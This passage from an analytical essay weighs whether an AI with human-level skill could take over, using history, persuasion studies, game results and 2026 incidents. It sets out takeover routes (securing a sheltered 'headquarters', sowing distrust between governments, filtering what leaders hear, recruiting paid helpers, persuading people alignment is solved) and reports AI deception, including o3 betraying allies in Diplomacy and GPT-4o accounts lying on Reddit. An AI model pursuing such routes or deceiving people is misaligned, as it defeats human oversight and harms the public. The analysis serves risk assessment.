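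Few leads would be both decisive and lasting against people who coordinate. Turning better science into weapons takes factories, energy and physical experiments as well as intelligence. Secrets leak, and Pimpale cites an argument that countries would sabotage a rival's AI project if they expected it to produce a decisive advantage. Nuclear-armed states can also retaliate, so the AI would have to destroy their weapons, prevent their leaders from ordering a strike, or withstand the damage. It might withstand damage more easily than a country would. Carlsmith notes that an AI may have no "return address" to strike back at, that biological weapons can't hurt it, and that it could keep backup copies. But people would have the advantage of infrastructure built to suit them.

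The faster AI improves, the larger the lead a head start gives. If some measure of AI ability doubles every 12 months, a system six months ahead of its nearest rival scores about 1.4 times as high. If ability doubles every month, it scores 64 times as high. Pimpale expects that, with present methods, going from human-level to strongly superhuman AI would take months or years, and that several projects might do it at about the same time. In that case, no single system would get very far ahead.

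### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it did not take over the world. But its lead was smaller than it sounds. According to The Past's *The ultimate arms race*, it had 9 bombs at the end of 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 at the end of 1948.

In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated what would happen if the air force attacked 70 Soviet target areas, mainly with atomic bombs, in about 30 days. Their report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues), assumed that every planned bomb would reach its target. It predicted up to 2.7 million deaths and a 30 to 40% cut in Soviet industrial capacity, but no surrender. Most Soviet citizens would become more willing to fight, and the Soviet army could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East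 until fuel shortages slowed it down.

The US lead in nuclear weapons was also short. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and American experts had not expected one before 1952, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*. US defense secretary Louis Johnson preferred for a while to believe that a Soviet laboratory had blown up by accident. An AI with human-level judgment could be just as wrong about how long its own lead would last.

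Some people wanted the United States to start a preventive nuclear war while it was the only country with nuclear weapons. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a summary of a chapter by Bostrom, names the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann as supporters, at least for a time. The American government instead proposed the Baruch plan in 1946, under which an international agency would have controlled nuclear weapons and no permanent member of the UN Security Council could have vetoed the penalties for breaking the rules. The plan collapsed because Stalin saw that America and its allies could easily outvote him.

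Bostrom gives three reasons why an AI might use a lead that the United States did not. People rarely stake everything on a gamble, but an AI's goals might make the gamble worthwhile. An AI acting as a single agent wouldn't need to worry about a faction on its own side turning against it. And it might be able to disarm its rivals without the enormous death toll of a nuclear first strike. But these reasons mostly concern willingness. Harmon and colleagues' estimate suggests that in early 1949 the United States couldn't have forced a surrender with bombs alone, however willing it was. By the summer of 1950 it had 299 bombs, so the outcome might have been different if its nuclear monopoly had lasted another five years.

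### Conquerors with small armies

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, disputes the idea that a conqueror must start out stronger than everyone else combined. He uses three cases from the early sixteenth century:

| Conqueror | European force | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, Mexico, from 1519 | About 500 men at first | The Aztec empire, with several million people | Took the capital in 1521 |
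| Francisco Pizarro, Peru, from 1532 | 168 soldiers | The Inca empire, which was larger | Captured the emperor at their first meeting |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean, 1506–1513 | Usually about 1,000 men | Several rich states, some of them with more cannons | Took a string of strategic ports |

None of these conquistadors had the united support of his own side. Cortés invaded Mexico against orders, and mid-campaign he had to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own, sent to arrest him. Pizarro's men later fought each other in a civil war.

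Kokotajlo thinks better technology explains only part of the conquistadors' success. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and gone home. He guesses that the rest was strategic and diplomatic cunning, which came from experience. The Spanish and Portuguese had subdued unfamiliar peoples before, while the Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with invaders like these.

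If that is right, the cases offer less support for a takeover by an AI with human-level strategic ability, because it would have no such edge over the best human strategists. Kokotajlo replies that if the conquistadors were *not* more cunning than their enemies, his conclusion is even stronger, since they won without that advantage. That follows only if an AI would have the other advantages that let them win. It might well have better weapons, but it couldn't count on finding an empire whose subjects were ready to revolt.

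Historians have pointed out how much the conquistadors owed to local allies. Jason Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight recent books and says it is misleading to ask how a small group of Spaniards defeated the armies of huge empires. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés made the final assault on the Aztec capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local allies, so roughly 99% of his army was local. The allies had their own reasons for fighting. One of the books Dyck reviews treats the fall of the city as the end of a larger war among the peoples of the region. Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, similarly says that native people saw a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part.

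The role of disease is more disputed. Smallpox spread through Mexico during the war, and Pizarro arrived in Peru during an epidemic and a civil war. After readers raised this, Kokotajlo added that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but he withdrew the qualification after reading three histories of the period. According to the Native American news organization ICT, Restall blames the Aztecs' defeat on disease, political rivalries and Spanish steel. Several of the other historians Dyck reviews put less weight on disease and technology. Albuquerque had no epidemic to help him, but he also had the smaller aim of just holding ports.

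The conquistador examples also have a selection problem. When someone asked Kokotajlo about conquistadors who failed, he guessed that between six and twelve parties had wandered around the Americas and starved. He added that the Americas had no other empires as large as those of the Aztecs and Incas, so the successes weren't a lucky few among many attempts on such empires.

I think the conquerors' reliance on allies makes these cases a better guide to what an AI might do, even though it makes the conquests less astonishing. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk he gave later in 2020, Kokotajlo describes takeover as getting people to obey you, with each victory bringing more allies for the next fight. The city-state of Tlaxcala joined Cortés to bring down the Aztecs, and the Spanish later broke their treaties with their allies. An AI could likewise help one group of people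 defeat another and end up ruling both. Kokotajlo suggests that the AI might start as an adviser to the winning side.

Human-level political skill is enough for this only if the victims are as unprepared as the Tlaxcalans were. People have been writing about AI takeover for decades, and warning can make a great difference. In the nineteenth century, Japan's leaders saw Western powers defeat China in the Opium Wars, and they modernized their army and economy quickly enough to keep their country independent.

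Keeping control was also harder than winning it. The Inca ruler Manco, whom the Spanish had installed as a puppet, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. Spain did not fully dominate the region until 1572, 40 years after Pizarro arrived.

### Opponents who have AI too

An AI trying to take over today would mostly face organizations that have AI of their own. Carlsmith's most relevant point here is that an AI could outperform the best individuals without outperforming the best collectives. It might plan as well as any living general and still lose to a general staff using other AI systems. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman expect people with such help to hold their own even against an AI that is good at long-range planning.

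The AI could try to overcome this by improving itself, but Carlsmith doubts that it would always be able to. Improving itself might require a lot of computing power, new data, and physical trial and error. If its original training was extremely expensive, training a better successor could cost even more, and a chip factory costs billions of dollars.

Carlsmith also expects people to learn from early failures. Suppose an AI steals money or seizes some infrastructure before people stop it. Companies might recall products, governments might pass laws, and countries might sign agreements, so the next AI would face tighter controls. A frightening enough incident could lead to a worldwide ban on some kinds of automated system. People have held back from powerful technologies before. Accidents led countries such as the United States to build less nuclear power, nobody clones humans, and fewer countries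 have nuclear weapons than Carlsmith would have predicted in 1950.

This kind of correction works best if AI improves gradually. In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), the researcher says he expects AI systems to be in use throughout the economy before any of them can do catastrophic damage. If they have a serious fault, people should see it cause smaller failures first.

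### Late and divided responses

People may see a problem coming and still fail to deal with it. Carlsmith's example is climate change. A scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began discussing it at the highest levels in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus started to form in the 1980s, but emissions kept rising. Garfinkel uses the same example more hopefully. He thinks we are much better off knowing that the climate will change than if we woke up one day to find it completely different.

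Carlsmith describes several other ways in which correction could fail. AI might improve too quickly for people to learn from one incident before the next. A company might also fix the behavior it can see without fixing its cause. If it penalizes a model for lying, the model may learn only to avoid lies that get detected. And if safer AI is more expensive or less capable, cautious companies and governments will fall behind reckless ones unless they all agree to use the safer AI.

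A human-level strategist could make such an agreement harder to reach by exploiting the distrust that already exists between the United States and China. It could tell each government, perhaps truthfully, that the other was still using the systems both had promised to shut down. Cortés did something like this in Mexico, where he found enemies of the Aztecs and gave them a reason to act.

Some people hope that if many companies and governments have powerful AI, the AIs will stop one another from taking over. Karnofsky answers that this balance of power doesn't help if the AIs all want something different from what humans want and are willing to work together. The outcome then depends on how many AIs there are, and what resources they have, compared with humans. Rivals sometimes cooperate at a third party's expense, as European empires did when they divided up most of Africa. But AIs from different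 companies would have to find each other, agree on terms and trust each other to keep them, all while people were watching, and any of them might do better by reporting the plot.

Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough. He compares the situation to a civil war or a revolution, where people who have kept quiet for years start fighting as soon as they see a chance of winning together. This is a fair description of how revolts begin, but most armed revolts fail, including more than 90% of those since 2010 in Chenoweth's data.

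An AI might not have to beat everyone at once. Karnofsky imagines it acquiring a "headquarters", a site that officially belongs to human allies, where it could run copies of itself safely. It could then grow until attacking it no longer seemed worthwhile, as is the case with many small countries today, while people remained unsure of its full intentions. Carlsmith likewise considers cases where people share power with an AI because they can't remove it, or don't think removing it is worth the consequences. He thinks the situation would already be dire, because an AI with long-term goals would have every reason to keep gaining power.

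### Political skill in games

The board game Diplomacy is a rough test of whether an AI can exploit rivalries like these. Seven players compete for control of Europe. Nobody is strong enough to win alone, so they negotiate in private, make alliances and betray each other, and they usually unite against anyone who gets too far ahead.

In 2022, researchers at Meta reported that their AI, CICERO, could play Diplomacy at a human level. It played 40 online games against 82 people, who didn't know that one of their opponents was an AI. Its average score was more than double theirs, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. But negotiation may have contributed little to this result. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan et al., 2024), a study of about two dozen more games, found that CICERO won mainly through tactics and had trouble with deception and persuasion.

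General-purpose language models have since learned to play too. In 2025 the media company Every had a range of them compete, and OpenAI's o3 was the most successful, largely because it deceived the others. In one game, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to winning until o3 organized a coalition against it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had been Gemini's ally, but o3 won it over by promising a four-way draw, which the rules did not allow. Then o3 betrayed Claude and won. The other players united against the leader, consistent with the balance-of-power argument, but the player that organized them was the one that benefited.

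AI does well in business negotiations by using familiar human methods and some that work only on machines. Vaccaro and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, held a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then bargained with each other more than 100,000 times. Warm negotiators generally did better. Some entrants also used prompt injection, which means putting instructions in a message in the hope that the other AI will obey them. A government that let AI negotiate for it would have to worry about prompt injection.

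Language models have shown less political judgment in war games. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They reasoned about what their opponents believed and sometimes gave false signals about their intentions. But at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the 21 games, and no model gave in completely. A real leader who behaved this way would give other countries a strong reason to form an alliance.

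The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than all of these and probably play better. But a game lasts a few hours, everyone knows the rules, and a player who breaks a promise can start the next game with a clean reputation. These results suggest that AI can match good human players at short contests like these, but they are weak evidence that it could hold together a coalition of real governments for years.

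### How people responded in 2026

The AI incidents of 2026 were a small test of whether people correct their mistakes. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced on August 18 a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A research model then gained limited internet access, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1.

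*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the changes OpenAI made. The company's most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. This response took weeks rather than years and is much like the feedback Carlsmith predicted.

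The response to the breach of the Australian Medicare portal went less well, because the government heard about it only three months later. The prime minister then called the incident "completely unacceptable", although its direct effects were minor, and the government began planning tougher rules. A government can't respond to an incident it doesn't know about, and Australia's relied on the company whose agent had caused the breach to tell it.

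Neither case involved an opponent that was trying to keep people from coordinating. The pauses were also short and covered only OpenAI's own models. A year-long pause would be a much harder test, because rivals could use the time to overtake any company that stopped.

### Speed, numbers and trust

The three months that passed before Australia learned of the breach would be far too long in a coup, where the first few hours can decide the result, but might not matter if an AI needed several years to build factories and weapons. OpenAI's 35-second shutdown would help in a fast crisis, but only once somebody had noticed the problem and given the order. An AI that couldn't outthink its opponents would therefore do best to act quickly and leave them little time to consult each other.

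Having more defenders helps people if any one of them can stop the AI. Suppose ten organizations each have an independent 30% chance of noticing its preparations, and one alarm is enough to stop it. The AI would get past all ten only about 3% of the time, compared with 70% if there were only one. But if the AI needs just one country to shelter it, having more countries to ask helps the AI. If each of ten countries has a 95% chance of refusing, there is still a 40% chance that at least one will agree.

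Much also depends on whether the defenders can trust their own AI. If they can, an AI with human-level strategic ability will face people who plan as well as it does and can match much of its speed and technical skill. If they can't, they may have to switch off the systems that run their networks and analyze their intelligence when they most need them. Even a false rumor that these systems had changed sides might make them do this.

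## How far could persuasion alone carry a takeover?

An AI would need much less force if it could persuade people to hand over power, or to do nothing while it took power. American election campaigns are the best-measured attempts to change minds on a large scale, because researchers can randomly choose which voters a campaign contacts and compare them with the rest.

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 experiments of this kind with nine new ones. Its best estimate of how much letters, phone calls and doorstep conversations affect Americans' choice of candidate in a general election is zero. The nine new experiments, which tested doorstep canvassing, increased the evidence on personal contact about tenfold and also found an average effect of zero. Kalla and Broockman guess that television and online advertising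 have no effect either, but they had fewer studies of it.

Contacting voters many months before an election often changes what they say soon afterwards, but the change fades before they vote. In the last couple of months, the same methods usually don't have even a brief effect. Kalla and Broockman argue that by then voters have heard the arguments on the news and remembered what they care about, and can rely on the candidate's party. Campaigns do better in primaries and ballot measures, where party labels don't settle the choice. Rival campaigns canceling each other out can't fully explain the lack of effect, because the rivals didn't know which voters the experimenters had picked and so couldn't aim a response at only those voters.

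Later advertising experiments also found very small effects. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) showed 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential race to 34,000 people, and the average ad shifted vote choice by about 0.7 percentage points. Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) studied an eight-month, $8.9 million online campaign against Donald Trump in 2020 among two million voters. The campaign had no detectable effect on overall turnout, though it seems to have raised turnout by 0.4 points among people who leaned toward Joe Biden.

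An AI's early requests might meet less resistance than a candidate's. Most people don't yet decide by party whether AI should run the power grid, for example, so the question is more like a ballot measure than a candidate election. That would change once politicians took sides.

### Experiments with AI

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models try to persuade British adults on 707 political issues. The 76,977 participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation averaging nine minutes. The most persuasive version of OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted people's ratings by almost 12 points compared with a control group.

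Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. After a month, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Giving the models information about the person they were talking to added less than half a point to the effect. Using facts worked best, and models told to use information were 27% more persuasive than models told to be as persuasive as they could. However, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

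The researchers also found that a model doesn't have to be very large to be persuasive. They took a small model with freely available weights and had a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching an older version of GPT-4o.

A study published in *Nature* the same year tested AI persuasion during real election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. The researchers randomly assigned voters to talk with an AI that supported one of the leading candidates, according to Simon (2026) in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*. The AI again seemed to persuade people through facts and evidence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, puts the effects at several times those of typical political ads, although such ads have small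 effects.

AI has since beaten expert human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations, most of them about ten British policy questions. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters, and professional canvassers who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations. They could prepare in advance and win £1,000 bonuses. AI still beat both the debaters and the canvassers by about 6 points, and its total effect was nearly double the canvassers'.

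Some of the debaters then got a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have said at key moments. They still lost to the AI, and matched it only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a human.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | Beat every group of humans |
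| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | Tied with coached debaters |
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | Lost to unrestricted AI |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | Lost to unrestricted AI |

The AI was apparently more persuasive because it made more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted and about 12 when restricted, and the number of claims also predicted how persuasive humans were. Whether the claims were true hardly mattered. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to think their partner had made things up.

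So these models seemed to have roughly the persuasive skill of human experts, but could write faster than any human. The tie doesn't prove equal skill, because the researchers told every model to rely on facts, and another approach might work better in short messages. The experiments also didn't test speech, or persuasion between people who already know each other.

The fourth experiment measured behavior by giving each participant a £1 bonus, any part of which they could donate to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an analysis for the research organization Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that gifts of less than a pound may reveal little about larger decisions. Giving a stranger the password to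 a data center, for example, is a much larger decision.

Most of the effect also wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, a median of ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level the researchers couldn't detect. After four and a half months, they found no effect on how much people gave from a new £1 bonus.

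Changing people's opinions may not change what they do, either. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models try to get people to sign real British petitions without revealing this aim. The later paper on expert persuaders cites this work as showing that effects on attitudes and behavior can be uncorrelated, and that conversations packed with information are less effective at getting people to act politically.

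### From the laboratory to the world

AI already persuades people better than human experts do in short text conversations, but it hasn't gained comparable influence over populations. Linch guesses that AI's overall persuasive ability lies between the median person's and the median professional's, well below that of the best humans. Linch defines persuasion much more broadly, to include building relationships, holding attention and inventing ideologies, and gives more weight to AI's apparently small real-world effects than to the experiments.

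Tadepalli looked for those effects in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of this. Yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because ads involve no conversation and polls can be wrong for many reasons. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

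Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion", because the participants signed up to listen and probably don't hold their views very strongly. Simon agrees that arguing well is the easy part and getting someone's attention is harder. Outside the lab, people can also leave, ask a friend, or hear the other side an hour later.

Distaste for AI might make people less willing to listen, but the evidence is mixed. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 3,600 people how interested they would be in talking with a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. The average answer was 3.6 out of 7 in the United States and 3.8 in Britain, and it made no difference whether a human or an AI would do the talking. But people found AI outreach less acceptable and were more inclined to avoid campaigns that used it in future.

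Once a conversation has begun, people may even be easier to persuade if they know they are talking to an AI. In the experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), a language model argued with every participant, but some thought they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade a machine. The topics were harmless, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, so people might argue back more about something that mattered to them.

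Experiments can also understate how persuasive AI could be, because researchers have to follow ethical rules. Linch describes an exception, in which Zurich researchers secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts lied freely, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counselor, and they ranked around the 98th percentile of users for changing minds. The same model ranked around the 78th percentile in OpenAI's test, which had contractors rate written arguments. A misaligned AI would presumably be at least as willing to lie as those accounts were, but its audience would seldom have asked for counterarguments.

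### The arithmetic of reach

A rough formula shows how much the difficulty of getting heard matters:

people changed = *N* × *a* × *e* × *r*

Here *N* is the number of people the AI approaches, *a* is the share of them who talk with it, *e* is the share of those talking with it who change their minds, and *r* is the share of those persuaded who still hold the new view when it matters.

The best figures for *a* come from campaigns that used AI chatbots to text voters in 2026. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that these chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day. Before a Wisconsin Supreme Court election, the group Defend Our Courts texted more than 1.1 million undecided voters, and it told Wisconsin Public Radio that over 10,000 replied, or about 1%.

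Other campaigns' figures are similar. OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026) quotes a partner at the texting firm Vector Political, who counted 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts, or about 1%. He also said that 5% to 10% of people respond. Both figures could be right if the firm texts the same people repeatedly or doesn't count every reply as a conversation. Only 10% to 20% of those who respond exchange ten or more texts. All these counts come from campaigners and their suppliers, who have little reason to understate them.

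An AI doesn't have to approach people to persuade them if they already consult it. Stanford University's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* cites surveys in which 10% to 15% of Americans use chatbots to learn about elections. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that some of these chatbots recommend candidates and get facts about voting wrong.

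For *e*, we assume that a 13-point average shift means 13 in every 100 people change sides. This is generous to the AI, because everyone might move a little without anyone changing sides. For *r*, we use 15%, the share of the effect that remained after ten months.

| Per million people | Unsolicited texts | Chatbots people already consult |
|---|---|---|
| Talk with the AI | 10,000 (1%) | 120,000 (12%) |
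| Change sides (13% of those) | 1,300 | 15,600 |
| Still changed ten months later (15% of those) | About 200 | About 2,300 |

The figures for texts could explain why nobody can find AI persuasion in election results. If a chatbot changes 1,300 minds per million people, the effect is far too small for polls to detect, even though the chatbot argues better than a champion debater. The lack of a visible swing is therefore evidence that AI has trouble reaching people, but it is only weak evidence of how persuasive AI is when it does reach them.

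Getting people to do something they already favor is easier than changing their minds. Ordinary text messages raised turnout in the 2018 midterms by 0.25 percentage points, according to Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly, study finds*. That is 2,500 extra voters per million people, nearly twice the number shown changing sides in the first column.

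Chatbots that people already use are more worrying. If repeated conversations stopped the effect from fading, which nobody has properly tested, about 1.6% of the population would keep their new opinion, enough to decide a close election. That is slightly more than the 1.3% who took part in the average nonviolent uprising since 2010, but changing an opinion takes much less commitment than marching, and most of those uprisings failed anyway. The AI would also have to push in the same direction in a huge number of conversations that users could save and compare. Anyone could test for such a bias by asking the same political question a thousand times.

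Money doesn't remove the limit on reach. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $74, including the cost of getting people to talk to it, compared with $100 by the usual methods. At that price, persuading ten million voters would cost roughly $500 million to $700 million, and more if the later ones were harder to reach than the first. The saving would help a campaign, but it is much too small to give an AI control over a population.

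### A susceptible few

An average doesn't show whether a few people respond very strongly. The essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* points to "AI psychosis", in which some users have damaged their own lives under the influence of existing chatbots. Ordinary experiments would miss such people if they were rare. If one person in 10,000 were extremely susceptible, the 6,923 people whom AI and human experts tried to persuade in the 2026 experiments would probably include one or none. A chatbot with 100 million users would already be talking to about 10,000 of them.

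Smaller differences between people are harder to exploit. Working America, the canvassing organization behind Kalla and Broockman's new experiments, ran early trials to find out which voters responded to its canvassers. In one state, according to Kalla and Broockman's summary, choosing voters this way produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing them by polls, past experience and intuition. But the method needs large trials and works only in some elections. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck looked for groups of voters on whom ads worked much better, and found similarly small effects in every group. An AI with millions of users could constantly run trials like Working America's, which no campaign can afford to do.

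The people most susceptible to persuasion may not be much use for a takeover, since few of them are likely to command troops or manage data centers. An AI might do better to offer helpers money or appeal to their existing interests, which would hardly require changing their minds.

### A few people with power

An AI might be able to take over by persuading only a handful of people, if they held the right positions. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests starting with the heads of AI companies, who tend to be optimistic about AI and fond of what they have built. An AI that won one of them over could hide spyware in the code the company's models write for customers and reach the company's users through chat.

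But leaders are already surrounded by skilled persuaders. Generals, lobbyists and officials compete for their attention, and many of them exaggerate the importance of their own field or have aims the leader doesn't share. This causes problems, but democracies have survived it, partly because advisers contradict one another. An AI that argued only as well as the best human adviser would be one more adviser competing for attention. The experiments are weak evidence of how well it would persuade a leader, because their participants were online volunteers without staff to check 37 claims for them. The attempt would also be risky for the AI, since a leader who wasn't persuaded could order an investigation.

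This protection is weaker if the AI also controls what the leader hears. A president might use it to summarize documents, prepare for meetings and judge what the other advisers say. It could then influence decisions just by leaving information out. It would get this position by being useful and reliable for years, which takes patience but no unusual skill at persuasion.

Humans have gained this kind of influence over leaders before. Choi Soon-sil held no government post, but her friend Park Geun-hye, the president of South Korea, let her edit speeches, and Choi used the connection to get money from large companies. Journalists exposed her role in October 2016. Parliament impeached Park within two months, and the constitutional court removed her from office in March 2017. Choi didn't need superhuman skill to influence a president, but her influence didn't extend to the institutions that could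 remove Park.

### Would a slight advantage be enough?

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI wouldn't have to be much more persuasive than the best humans to take over, because humans such as Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon have taken over countries. An AI could back several ambitious people at once and give more help to those who made progress, so it would depend less on luck than those leaders did. It could also wait for a crisis, as Lenin did.

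These men didn't win power by persuasion alone. Hitler's party received 37% of the vote in July 1932 and 33% that November. He became chancellor in January 1933 because a few conservatives around President Hindenburg thought they could control him. The Bolsheviks won about a quarter of the vote for Russia's Constituent Assembly in 1917, then dissolved it by force, and Napoleon also relied on soldiers. The German case does support the idea that a few well-placed people can matter more than millions of voters, but the conservatives who helped Hitler had badly misjudged him.

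Some readers of the essay doubt that AI will soon surpass the best human persuaders. One argues that evolution has long selected for persuasiveness but hardly for mathematical ability, so AI should surpass us much earlier in mathematics. Another points out that cult leaders rely on more than words. Charles Manson, for example, controlled his followers partly through drugs and power games.

A slight advantage is also worth little if the other side has it too. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that if both sides can use the best persuasive AI, power may pass to whoever supplies it and decides which positions it will argue for. If both sides relied on the same misaligned model, it could favor whichever side better served its goals, for instance by giving the other side slightly worse arguments.

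One commenter asks what a very persuasive AI would do with its influence if it still needed humans to keep civilization running. Another replies that it would convince everyone that alignment was solved, speed up the building of robots that could replace human workers, and then take over. This plan would take less persuasive skill than winning an election or converting a president, because many companies and governments already want to believe their AI is safe, and the people who wanted them to stop would have to do most of the persuading.

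## Could human collaborators replace superhuman social skill?

An AI that couldn't win over a population might still get a few hundred people to work for it. Until robots are good enough, it would need people to rent buildings, sign contracts, install hardware and handle chemicals. Karnofsky relies on such helpers when he argues that AIs with only human-level ability could defeat humanity. In one of his scenarios, an AI breaks into enough servers to run a few copies of itself, then recruits a few people, who rent more servers for it in return for the money it makes them. Outsiders would see a small trading firm.

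Carlsmith lists four ways an AI could get human labor:

| Route | Carlsmith's examples | A difficulty for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Wages, including for illegal work | It needs money and a way to check the work |
| Promises | Wealth, power, health, happiness | Nobody could make it keep its word after it won |
| Persuasion | Tailored content, deception, moral appeals | People it has deceived may find out |
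| Coercion | Physical threats, blackmail | A frightened victim has a reason to call the police |

People use all four on each other, and none of them requires superhuman skill.

### How spies and criminals find helpers

Money was the most common motive among Americans who spied during the Cold War. Among those who began later, loyalty to another country became much more common. Few acted under threat. Most of the Cold War spies volunteered, so the Soviet officers who ran them didn't have to persuade them to spy. An AI that is hiding its goals would find it harder to attract volunteers because it can't advertise, whereas anyone who wanted to sell secrets to Moscow knew where the Soviet embassy was.

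The US Navy communications specialist John Walker walked into that embassy in 1967 and sold codes for about 17 years. He recruited his friend Jerry Whitworth, partly by letting him think the buyer might be Israel, and later recruited his own brother and son. His daughter refused to join. In 1984 Whitworth wrote anonymously to the FBI, offering to expose the ring in return for immunity. Later that year, Walker's former wife reported Walker. He recruited well enough to build a spy ring but couldn't keep everyone who knew about it loyal.

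Hired criminals are also often unreliable. In 2013 a businessman in southern China offered a hitman 2 million yuan to kill a rival. The hitman kept half and hired someone else, and the job was passed on until it reached a fifth man, who was offered 100,000 yuan. He decided it wasn't worth the risk, warned the target, and photographed him tied up as false proof of the killing. A court jailed the businessman and all five hitmen in 2019. An AI that hired people through intermediaries would have the same trouble checking what they had done.

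Recruiters don't need to meet the people they hire. Dylan Earl, a young Briton, made contact with Russia's Wagner Group through the messaging app Telegram, and in March 2024 he organized an arson attack on a London warehouse that held goods for Ukraine. Police caught him within weeks but couldn't reach his contacts. An AI could have sent the same messages. It could recruit arsonists this way, but probably not people who can run a weapons laboratory for years without attracting attention.

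### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo recruited people who could run laboratories. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, more in Russia, and hundreds of millions of dollars. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, had attracted young scientists and set some of them to work on weapons for mass killing.

They mostly failed. In 1993 members sprayed anthrax from the roof of a Tokyo building, but they used a practically harmless vaccine strain, and nobody died. The group then built a plant to produce 70 tons of the nerve agent sarin but never got it working properly. It made smaller amounts elsewhere and used sarin to kill eight people in Matsumoto in 1994. In March 1995, expecting a police raid, it hurriedly made an impure batch and released it on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and injuring thousands. Police raided the group's buildings two days later and arrested Asahara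 within two months.

Asahara could get total obedience from a small circle but had little influence over anyone else. When he and 24 followers ran for parliament in 1990, they all lost. His circle wasn't completely loyal either. Kazuaki Okazaki, who had helped murder a lawyer and his family for the group in 1989, left a few months later and, trying to extract money from Asahara, anonymously sent the police a map showing where the lawyer's baby son was buried. The police searched, found nothing, and left the group alone for another five years.

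Aum mainly lacked technical competence, not money or willing helpers. That makes its failure less reassuring about AI, because an AI with human-level social skill could still be a far better scientist than anyone Asahara recruited. Such an AI might have noticed that the anthrax strain was harmless. But inexperienced people can still make mistakes with equipment when they have good advice, and the police were closing in anyway. Even a much deadlier attack wouldn't have put Asahara in charge of Japan.

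### Persuasion as finding deals

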